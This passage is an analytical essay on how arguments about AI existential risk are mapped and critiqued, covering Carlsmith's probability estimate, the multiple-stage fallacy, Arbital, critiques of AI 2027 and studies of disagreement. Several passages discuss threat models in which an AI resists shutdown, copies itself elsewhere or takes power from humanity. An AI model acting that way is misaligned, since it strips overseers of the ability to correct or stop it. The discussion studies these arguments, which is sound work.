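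Carlsmith tells readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Low and high estimates for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his own total to more than 10%. He would also add a percentage point or two because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. To see whether the number of steps had distorted the result, he condensed the argument to three premises, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%. The total was again about 5%, but he admits this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

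Other people divide the case differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises in a table. One of its claims, that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, isn't a separate premise in his version. No division is uniquely correct, so the final number depends partly on who divides the argument.

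### Is it a fallacy to multiply stages?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump was through four of them and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%. With two stages left, it should have been 25% by Silver's numbers.

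Yudkowsky used this as his example when he described the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. He thinks people who multiply stages tend to make three mistakes:

- They don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought.
- They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

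His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he *had* made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. A commenter defended part of the criticism. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, and then the later stages would probably go better too. It is hard to properly imagine how earlier successes would change the later odds when estimating some thirty probabilities.

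Other commenters objected to the name because it doesn't make clear whether the fallacy is dividing an event into stages or making mistakes while doing so. They also objected that people can use it to dismiss a calculation without finding an error in it. One commenter quoted a forecasting tournament participant who said that the top forecasters multiplied stages all the time.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, raised the same concern about Carlsmith's report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he assigns probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of the short version, which multiply to 77%. He suspects even 77% is too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

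The fallacy can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%, though, because both men multiplied the same three premises. Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. His estimate is 1.3 times as high for the first premise, 2.7 times for the second, and almost 5 times for the third. So they disagree most about whether misaligned systems, once in use, would take power from humanity. Even if they agreed about when powerful AI will arrive, their totals would still differ widely.

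Good Judgment, a forecasting company, also asked people with excellent forecasting records to review the report. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their overall estimate was 1%, and that they gave the last three premises 25%, 5% and 40%. Those three numbers multiply to 0.5%, so even if the first three premises were certain, the product would be only half of the group's overall estimate. Even if every forecaster is consistent, a group's typical answers to separate questions don't have to multiply to its typical overall answer, so an estimate built from group averages may not match the group's overall estimate.

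### The same trick can make disaster look likely

A more recent dispute is about a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone or take control from humanity. He listed five ways to avoid this, each with its chance of working if the earlier ones fail:

- We never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals (70%).
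- Better methods fix the problem (70%).
- People see a near miss and shut the AI down (60%).
- The AI isn't able to defeat humanity (20%).

Disaster requires all five to fail, and 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 is 2.6%.

Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes that Yudkowsky described. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this and said that his probabilities were conditional. Harms replies that saying this doesn't guarantee that he conditioned them correctly. This matters for the second and third lines, because the failure of ordinary training would be evidence that the problem is hard, which should lower our confidence in better methods. Lowering the third line from 70% to 40% would double the total to 5.2%. The list also leaves out people who deliberately use an obedient AI to cause a disaster. Bentham's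 Bulldog estimates that risk separately at 8%, about three times his total for the route he divided into stages.

Harms also shows that the method can exaggerate danger. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99%, which sounds modest. If they do the same for every year, the chance of surviving all hundred is only 37%. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out a similar problem with listing alternative routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one happens. If the true chance of each is 2%, the total is only 18%, but few readers could say why 10% was wrong for any particular route.

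Calling an argument a multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a weak rebuttal unless the critic also identifies a stage that isn't necessary, a probability that is too low once the earlier stages have happened, or a route the argument leaves out.

### Does mapping make people reason better?

Cullen and colleagues tested this at Princeton University. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from real philosophy papers. They worked in small groups, spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises and got individual feedback. At the start and end of the course, they and 56 other first-year students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

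The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right at the end than at the start, while the others improved by about half a question, a difference of d = 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). A grader who didn't know who had taken the seminar also marked 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students on a philosophy lecture course. The seminar students understood the arguments better and presented them more accurately, with an overall difference of d = 0.87 (0.26 to 1.48).

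These are large effects for a university course, but the researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. The seminar students also started about 1.5 questions behind, and people with low scores tend to improve more when they retake a test. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. More importantly, the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments, so the practice and feedback may have helped more than the diagrams did. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and report that some other recent studies of mapping found only slight gains on LSAT questions. In a broader review in *Argumentative Reasoning*, Ricco (2025) finds that people who are good at arguing with reasons do better academically, whether they developed the skill naturally or through training.

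All this evidence is about people who learn to make maps. There is much less evidence on whether a finished map persuades someone who didn't help make it. *Knowledge-driven enhancements for task composition in bioinformatics* describes a small test of software that presents arguments about biological data. Nine of the 18 users preferred a diagram and eight preferred text. More than half of the biologists used their own knowledge of the data to override the software's conclusion. People with strong views about AI might override the conclusion of a map of that debate in the same way, though the test wasn't about persuasion.

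A critic can avoid the problem by using the map privately and publishing only what it reveals. For the self-preservation argument, that could be two sentences:

> An AI system can have a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish most tasks after a shutdown. This doesn't prove that it will resist, but it could resist even if nobody designed it to.

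### Maps of the whole debate

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) tried to map the whole AI risk debate instead of one argument. Their diagram shows the questions that divide researchers who work on making AI do what people intend. One is whether the first AI to match humans at most tasks will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, and another is whether its abilities will arrive in a sudden jump. People who answer yes to both have reason to want something close to proof that a system is safe before anyone runs it, while those who answer no can rely more on correcting mistakes along the way.

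Cottier and Shah made the diagram for researchers and left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among them, such as the orthogonality thesis. Outsiders do dispute that thesis. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values. Because the diagram omits the thesis, it has no place for her main objection.

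The arrows are also hard to interpret. They stand for evidence or looser connections rather than strict logical steps, so a reader has to guess how strong each one is. A commenter who asked about one arrow a few months later was told that the reason for it was no longer certain, because nobody had written it down in detail. Another arrow that might have made sense was left out to stay within the diagram's "clutter budget".

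The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) built on this diagram with a literature review and advice from experts. It also produced a first version of software that can attach probabilities to the map. Such models are often Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims that point to it. These networks handle dependence properly but require many probabilities. A claim that depends on three others needs eight, one for each combination of true and false, and a claim that depends on five needs 32. Experts have never had to form an opinion about most of these combinations.

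### Why Arbital failed

Arbital was the most ambitious of these projects. Yudkowsky designed it, and the programmer Alexei Andreev began building it in 2015. Its main subject was meant to be AI safety. The plan was for it to start as a better Wikipedia, with explanations suited to what each reader already knew, and then become a place for high-quality debate. The team turned to mathematics first because they worried that a site about AI safety alone wouldn't earn much respect. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day.

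The founders' announcement, *What's up with Arbital?*, says that the maths explanations failed because the team couldn't find enough people willing to spend the time writing good ones. The team then switched to debate. Bloggers could create a page for a single claim, readers could vote on how likely it was, and other writers could use the same claim in their own posts. This would have let people see exactly where they disagreed. But Andreev found almost nobody willing to work for better online debates, though almost everyone wanted them. He burned out, and the company closed.

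Arbital also had problems from which we can learn little about argument maps. For a long time, Yudkowsky was its only serious user, and the team built complicated features that nobody else needed. Volunteers write Wikipedia, so a lack of willing writers isn't inevitable. One mathematician invited to contribute to Arbital preferred a question-and-answer site, where he got thanks and credit for his answers. Still, mapping claims takes more work than blogging and brings smaller rewards. Arbital has since closed, but its page on the multiple stage fallacy is now on the Alignment Forum as an ordinary article.

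### Letting AI draw the map

Language models can now do much of the argument mapping that Arbital's volunteers wouldn't do. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that turns written arguments about AI risk into maps and then into Bayesian networks. Meyer tried it on Carlsmith's report, and it extracted both the argument's structure and its probabilities. Others have used AI to map arguments from podcasts about AI risk.

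Carlsmith's report is easy to map because he numbered his premises and gave each a probability. Most people who argue about AI do neither, so the software has to supply what they left out. An implicit premise the model invents looks just like one the author relied on, and a straw man is harder to notice in a tidy diagram. Meyer argues that mistakes can be useful, since a passage the software can't turn into a clear structure may be ambiguous in the original, but someone has to compare the map with the text to find this out.

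Automatically generated probabilities need even more care. If an author writes that something is "quite likely" and the software records 75%, that number comes from the software, and multiplying five such numbers makes the result look far more precise than anything the author said. It is safer to have a model draft the list of premises, then check each one against the author's words and ask the author which ones they accept.

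## Point-by-point critique in technical online communities

Critics in technical online communities are more likely to quote a text and answer it passage by passage in a long post than to map its argument first. This can expose every weak step in the argument, but it can also make the important step hard to find among dozens of minor ones.

### From Usenet to LessWrong

The habit of replying point by point comes from email and Usenet, a network of discussion groups that started in 1980. Software put a ">" in front of each line of the earlier message, and people typed their replies between the quoted lines. Quoting was useful because computers on Usenet passed messages to one another, and a reply could arrive before the message it answered. *Netiquette Guidelines*, a 1995 guide to online manners, advised people to quote just enough of the original to give context.

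Bloggers turned the line-by-line reply into a piece written for their own readers, which the target might never see. In December 2001 the British journalist Robert Fisk described how a crowd of Afghan refugees had beaten him, and wrote that in their place he would have done the same. Andrew Sullivan and other bloggers attacked the article passage by passage, and "fisking" became the word for this kind of reply.

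These exchanges became less one-sided on LessWrong, which opened in 2009, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The person being critiqued is often a member of the same site and can reply in the comments, so readers find the critique and the reply on one page. Readers also vote on posts, and posts with high scores are more visible.

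### Norms for critics and their targets

In his 2008 essay *How to Disagree*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham ranked replies from worst to best. The examples in the table are replies to someone who says, "Every data centre has a main switch, so we can always turn a dangerous AI off."

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Name-calling | "You're an idiot." |
| Attacking the author | "You work for an AI company, so of course you think that." |
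| Responding to tone | "How can you be so flippant about extinction?" |
| Contradiction | "No, we can't always turn it off." |
| Counterargument | "AI is dangerous anyway, because criminals use it for fraud." |
| Refutation | "You say every data centre has a main switch, but some have several." |
| Refuting the central point | "You say we can always turn it off, but it could copy itself elsewhere first." |

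Graham thought that a reply's level limits how convincing it can be, though even a reply at the top level can be wrong. He also warned about people who refute only minor points. This is especially tempting in a point-by-point critique, where every item can be a real refutation, like the remark about several switches, without any of them refuting the central point.

Yudkowsky's *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* (2018) asks people to judge each step of an argument by whether it follows, whatever they think of the conclusion. Someone who worries about AI should therefore object when an ally says that Geoffrey Hinton is worried, so we're all going to die.

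In an earlier essay, *Logical Rudeness* (2010), whose title he borrowed from the philosopher Peter Suber, Yudkowsky complains about people who drop a refuted argument and move on to another without admitting that the first one failed. For example, someone might answer a careful refutation of the off-switch argument by saying that AI will be too wise to hurt us. The critic then has to start again, and the speaker can still use the off-switch argument later.

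A LessWrong commenter proposed that anyone who debunks a bad argument should explain the limits of the debunking, especially if a stronger argument sounds similar. The commenter also said critics shouldn't imply that they have refuted a conclusion when they have only refuted bad arguments for it, and accused Yudkowsky and Soares of breaking both norms. One example was an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that the Sun's size wouldn't be enough reason for a superintelligence to spare Earth a little sunlight. A stronger argument is that AI might care about people very slightly, and sparing them would take almost none of its resources. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives this as a reason he thinks a misaligned AI would have a less than 50% chance of killing everyone. Someone who had read only the essay might think Yudkowsky had refuted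 the stronger argument too.

### Steelmen and cruxes

A steelman is the strongest version of an opponent's argument that a critic can construct. Steelmanning keeps critics from dismissing a good idea because someone expressed it badly, but the opponent may not hold the view the critic constructs. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check, called the ideological Turing test. A critic explains the opposing view as if they held it, and passes if people who do hold it can't tell the critic from one of their own.

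A critic might steelman "we can just turn off the servers" as the claim that AI abilities will grow slowly enough for people to respond. That is a better argument, but refuting it won't change the mind of someone who was only thinking about servers. Steelmanning is more useful for finding out whether AI is dangerous, while the ideological Turing test is more useful for answering a particular person.

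The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure called double crux. Duncan Sabien described it on LessWrong in 2016, roughly as follows:

1. Find a claim that two people disagree about.
2. Make it specific enough that both know what they are disputing.
3. Look for a crux that they share, meaning a further disagreement that would change either person's mind about the claim.
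4. Imagine the crux settled each way, to check that it really would.
5. Start again with the crux as the new disagreement.

Suppose one person expects AI to cause a catastrophe and another doesn't, but both would switch sides if they changed their minds about whether smaller accidents will come first. They can then set aside their other differences and argue about that question. Finding such a shared crux takes both people, because someone writing a critique alone can list their own cruxes but only guess at the other side's.

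### Twenty-two answers to Maciej Cegłowski

In 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* paraphrases 22 of his arguments and answers them in turn.

Half of the arguments are about the technology. Cegłowski argues that a superintelligence without a body might have trouble controlling us, just as Stephen Hawking would have had trouble controlling a cat despite being much smarter than it. MIRI addresses the central point of this comparison by replying that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in its carrier, and that people are easier to persuade than cats.

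MIRI largely agrees with Cegłowski on another point. He asked how people who can't build a secure webcam are supposed to solve ethics and program it into an AI without a mistake. MIRI answers that nobody should try, and that researchers should look for ways to give AI limited tasks and make its design tolerate errors. Cegłowski's point works better as an argument for worrying than against it, since people who can't secure a webcam may build a superintelligence anyway.

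One of MIRI's answers contains a factual mistake. Cegłowski argued that children need years of contact with the world to become intelligent, so it's unclear how much faster an AI could develop. MIRI replied that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had probably played about as many training games as he had. Its developers generated 30 million games of self-play for just one stage of its training, while someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. The correct figure supports MIRI's view that computers can gain experience quickly, but it also means that AlphaGo learned far less from each game than a person does, which matters for skills a program can't practise against itself.

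The other 11 arguments are mostly about what believing in superintelligence does to people. Cegłowski compared the belief to a religion and warned that it gives people a hero complex. MIRI responded that a useful argument should work better against false claims than against true ones. You can call someone a clown whether they say 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, so the insult doesn't help us decide which answer is right. MIRI also imagined the agronomist Norman Borlaug, whose crops helped prevent famines, predicting that he would save a billion lives. Anyone who judged him by how such predictions usually turn out would have dismissed him.

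But nearly everyone who makes such a prediction is wrong, so it's reasonable to doubt it before looking at the evidence. MIRI partly accepts this, though it thinks appearances should count for much less once you have heard the arguments.

After all 22 answers comes a list of five cruxes. The writer would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski after giving up any one of these beliefs:

- An AI can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
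- Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
- AI can use that ability to improve itself, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
- There are strong economic incentives to build AI that tries to achieve its assigned goal as fully as possible.
- General problem-solving doesn't require empathy or moral restraint, so an AI without them is easier to build.

MIRI's cruxes would have made a better opening, because Cegłowski could have challenged one belief instead of defending 22 arguments. But they are only one side's cruxes, and MIRI acknowledges that finding shared ones would take a longer conversation. It's unclear whether Cegłowski ever answered, and there is no sign that either side changed its mind.

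### Max Harms and Bentham's Bulldog

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of disaster from misaligned AI. Harms answered the review passage by passage and talked to its author before publishing. Harms restated the five stages of the estimate in his own words, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the restatement was accurate, which comes close to passing an ideological Turing test.

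The conversation cleared up several things that the review had left unclear. For example, Bentham's Bulldog explained that his 10% chance of nobody building superintelligent agents covered any time until the very distant future, not just this century. He had also written that today's AI models are nice and friendly. When Harms objected, he conceded that "not agentic" described the models better than "nice", meaning that they did little to pursue goals of their own. Harms urged him to edit the review, since its readers wouldn't otherwise know.

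Harms also found an error by checking the sources. Yudkowsky had said in a podcast that people couldn't tell whether he or another researcher, Paul Christiano, was right, so they would hardly be able to check an AI's plan for making a superintelligence safe. Bentham's Bulldog took this to be about how fast AI will improve and called the remark irrelevant. Harms quoted the passage to show that Yudkowsky was talking about disagreements over AI safety itself.

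Harms apparently made a similar mistake. In the review, Bentham's Bulldog put a lot of hope in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people rate highly. Harms quoted the term correctly and discussed it with Bentham's Bulldog, then argued at length that this method is too weak and may soon be obsolete. A reader later pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had probably used "RLHF" as shorthand for ordinary training methods in general. Harms added a note admitting that much of the section "may fall flat" if so.

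Harms also used the kind of reasoning he was criticizing. He disputed the 60% chance of a shutdown after a near miss by arguing that five things would have to happen. The AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps with an 80% chance each have only about a one-in-three chance of all happening. The reply is clever, but it overlooks that a public frightened enough to unite would also be more likely to support a ban. Harms had accused Bentham's Bulldog of ignoring this kind of connection.

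Harms thinks his main disagreement with Bentham's Bulldog is over whether models such as Claude are already aligned. Bentham's Bulldog believes they are, while Harms believes they only look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. Harms calls this an old fight and doesn't expect to make much progress in it. He reports several clarifications and concessions from Bentham's Bulldog, but no change to the 2.6%.

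### titotal and the *AI 2027* model

*AI 2027* tells a story in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its authors, who run the AI Futures Project, reported almost a million visitors to their website within a few weeks. Alongside the story they published a model of when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025).

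One version of the model extends the trend in AI time horizons. Here, an AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The authors gave roughly a 40% chance to a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then:

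4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon doubles infinitely many times within 45 months, so it becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it would take to reach 2,000 hours, about one working year. The table leaves out the rest of the model, including the effect of AI speeding up research.

| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time than the last |
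|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 59 months | 34 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 49 | 221 months | 45 months |

Starting 60 billion times lower adds only 11 months to the forecast on the superexponential curve, compared with more than 13 years under steady doubling, so today's abilities hardly affect the superexponential forecast.

In the critique, titotal concedes that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period but finds little reason to choose it. Titotal fitted two curves that matched the same data about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

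About six months later, AI Futures Project published a long reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argues that an AI much more capable than people at everything would have an infinite time horizon, because it could do any task a person could, however long the task took. To reach infinity, the time horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. That is a good reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but it doesn't support this particular curve or show when the speed-up will start.

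The table summarizes how the authors responded to the main criticisms.

| Criticism | Authors' response |
|---|---|
| The model implies that AI sped up research in past years by an implausible amount | Accepted, and traced to a bug in the code |
| One argument for superexponential growth actually points the other way | Accepted, and removed |
| A graph they shared publicly didn't come from the model | Accepted, with an apology |
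| They fitted a curve to benchmark scores but didn't feed the result into the simulation | Agreed to explain this better, but defended adjusting the result by judgement |
| They gave superexponential growth too much weight | Rejected; they now think they gave it too little |
| People shouldn't base life decisions on a model like this | Rejected |

Fixing the bug delayed the model's median date for a superhuman coder (the date by which it gives a 50% chance of one) by nine months. The authors also addressed problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few small changes of their own. With Lifland's settings, these changes together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

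Johnson's part in this is easy to overlook because he didn't write a big post, as Lifland said on AXRP. Authors can evidently learn about their mistakes without a long public critique, but their readers may not hear about them.

In a comment under titotal's post, Lifland first wrote that the criticisms weren't strong enough to move the authors' overall median significantly, but later added that they plausibly would. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that in July 2025 he moved his own median for artificial general intelligence from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change to corrections to the model and to "downlift", evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. We can't tell how much each contributed.

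### Is a bad model better than none?

The errors were easier to settle than the question of what a model like this is for. To show how little the data constrain the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from less than a year away to never. The model's authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog.

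They drew a different lesson from it, however. They think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to make some assumption about when AI will be able to do a lawyer's job, even if they refuse to put a number on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another forum user, takes a similar view while calling titotal's critique "phenomenal". But titotal worries that people will mistake a rough model for rigorous research and make drastic plans because of it.

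The critic and the forecasters can both be right. A flawed model is useful to someone who knows its flaws, but it can do harm if impressive graphs make people more confident than they would otherwise have been. Even if the forecasters are right to keep forecasting, the critique helps reduce this overconfidence by showing readers how much of the result came from judgement.

The authors have since come closer to titotal's view of their old method. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, partly because people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

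Their dates have since moved earlier again. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main new evidence was an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. If they are right, the year in *AI 2027* will turn out to be a good estimate, but the 2025 model will still have been flawed.

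### What goes wrong in long critiques

The critique of *AI 2027* follows the order of the model, and titotal warns that it is "not ordered by severity". Its conclusion lists 11 problems without ranking them, so someone who skims it may remember that one data point on a graph was wrong and miss the curve that reaches infinity. A critic could prevent this by giving each objection a rough weight. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked for such weights on a list of reasons not to worry about AI. The list's author had left them out so that readers could decide for themselves.

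More objections also mean more chances to be wrong. If a critic has a 95% chance of being right about each of 22 independent points, the chance of being right about all of them is 0.95²², or about 32%. MIRI's AlphaGo comparison and Harms's reading of "RLHF" are examples of points that critics got wrong. The critique by titotal originally accused *AI 2027* of a falsehood for leaving a number out of the write-up, but the number was in a table, and titotal apologized. Someone who wants to avoid a critique's strongest objection can respond to a mistake like this instead.

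Quoting one sentence at a time can also hide the words that limit a claim, which may be in a different paragraph. Suppose a researcher spends a page describing a superintelligence and then writes, "Nobody could switch it off." Quoted alone, this looks like a claim about AI in general, and "I closed ChatGPT this morning" looks like a good answer.

Length also limits how many people read a post. Both titotal and Harms apologize for how long their posts are, and titotal adds that nobody should feel bad about skimming. Readers who skim may mainly notice the tone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, another response, thanks titotal for the substance of the post but objects to the word "bad" in its title, and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. Lifland likewise told AXRP he agreed with some of the specific criticisms but found the overall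 framing too dismissive of this kind of work.

### What votes can tell us

On the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal's post has a score of 286 and Harms's has 32. Harms's post has only two comments, one of which is an automatic summary. A third critique, Davies's *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, has a score of 18. Davies accuses *AI 2027* of citing reports that don't support its predictions. A commenter on that post agreed that this would be bad practice but found titotal's criticisms "much more concerning".

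That may be how voting should work, with the more serious criticism scoring higher. But people can vote for a post because they learned from it, already agreed with it or like its author, and the score doesn't separate these reasons. LessWrong added a separate agreement vote for comments in 2022 to address this. The scores also don't measure how many people read a post, since some members' votes count for more than others', most readers don't vote, and Harms and titotal also published their posts elsewhere.

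There is even less evidence about whether critiques change minds. Lifland keeps a dated record of his forecast and gives his reasons, so we know that he moved it. Another forecaster, who had read a draft of titotal's critique, admitted that some of the criticisms applied to their own forecast. Two examples, both of people who make forecasts themselves, can't show whether long critiques usually persuade ordinary readers, or whether a short reply would have worked as well.

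In the two exchanges where the target conceded something, the critic had contacted the target before publishing. Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors, and Bentham's Bulldog checked Harms's summary. Checking the text may have made them more willing to concede, but people who agree to read a draft are probably already more open to criticism.

### Why answer everything?

If a critic answers only the strongest of ten arguments, the other side can say that the remaining nine still stand. Answering all ten makes this evasion harder. It also shows readers that the critic hasn't picked only the easy targets, which they can't easily check in a short reply without reading the original.

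A public reply also leaves a record that anyone can check. It shows which of titotal's criticisms the *AI 2027* authors accepted, which they rejected and what they changed. If they later reused the argument they removed, a reader could link to their admission that it was flawed. The record also includes the critics' mistakes, because Harms and titotal marked their corrections instead of quietly rewriting the text.

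The best reason to be thorough is that critics don't always know which of their points matters most. The superexponential curve was one of titotal's main targets, and the authors responded that they wished they had given it more weight. A less prominent complaint, about what the model implied for the years before 2025, led to the discovery of a bug that moved the forecast by nine months. Titotal had blamed the equation for that problem, but the authors looked into it and found a coding error. If titotal had raised only the objection that looked most important, the bug might have remained.

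Readers can benefit from a point-by-point critique without reading all of it. A critic can state the central objection in the first paragraph, say how much of the argument would still hold if that objection is correct, and put the other points later for the author and anyone else who wants to check them.

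## What divides people on AI risk, and how far argument moves them

A critic can answer every point in an article without addressing the reason readers disagree with the critic. To find out where people disagree about AI, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast's guests include many of the best-known optimists and pessimists about AI.

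Language models did most of the work. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. In outline, the procedure was:

1. Summarize what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. Extract each conclusion and its premises, including premises that the guest relied on but never stated.
3. Label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.
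4. Pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic, and keep the pairs that nobody could hold together.
5. Find the premises that clash, and mark a clash as a root disagreement if it doesn't depend on any other.

This produced 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which relied on at least one unstated premise. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left unstated about a third of their causal claims and about 40% of their definitions and value judgements. A critic who checks only what someone said will miss many of the causal claims, which turn out to matter most.

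### Mechanisms and forecasts, more than facts

The table covers the debate about existential risk. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two columns would match. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Kind of premise | Share of the premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
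| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about how AI would cause or prevent a disaster, or about what will happen. Factual premises were the most common kind, but guests disagreed about them only half as often as would be expected from how many there were.

No fact-checker could settle even some of the disagreements that the software labelled as factual. In one of these, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagreed over whether arguments for existential risk make testable claims.

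Other debates about AI divide people differently. Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs are about forecasts. In the debate about AI companions, people also disagree about what a good relationship is. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes a companion chatbot, reported that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute such results, but he prefers real human interaction, and more data on users' moods wouldn't address his objection. This part of the study was small, and the larger role of values and definitions wasn't statistically significant.

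### How far to trust the software

Two doctoral students checked the software's work by extracting arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries and then reviewing the arguments it had extracted. In November 2025, at least one of them had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. When they repeated the exercise with output from June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found anything made up.

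That is reassuring about step 2, but the students worked from summaries, not the interviews, and they didn't check the later comparison between guests. The main evidence for that comparison is how often the models agreed. For existential risk, the two models that worked separately had both found about 74% of the clashes, and both matched the final decision on which clashes were roots about 73% of the time.

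In one published example, Yann LeCun argued that engineers will improve AI gradually and add safeguards as they go. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, argued that permanently controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion. The software found seven disagreements and traced four of them to a single question about the future, whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. If that is right, agreeing about the pace of progress would resolve those four. But Yampolskiy also argued that no complex software stays free of bugs forever, and slow progress wouldn't solve that problem.

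The broad pattern is more believable than any single classification because it is based on thousands of pairs. But it covers only the guests of one podcast, who gave their reasons to a host rather than to each other.

### Eight weeks of arguing

Some earlier evidence comes from a 2022 tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events, discussed threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Some observers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI.

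The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, tested this in April and May 2023 by having 22 people work together for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Eleven participants were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar experts whom the institute expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%.

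The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize that person's views.

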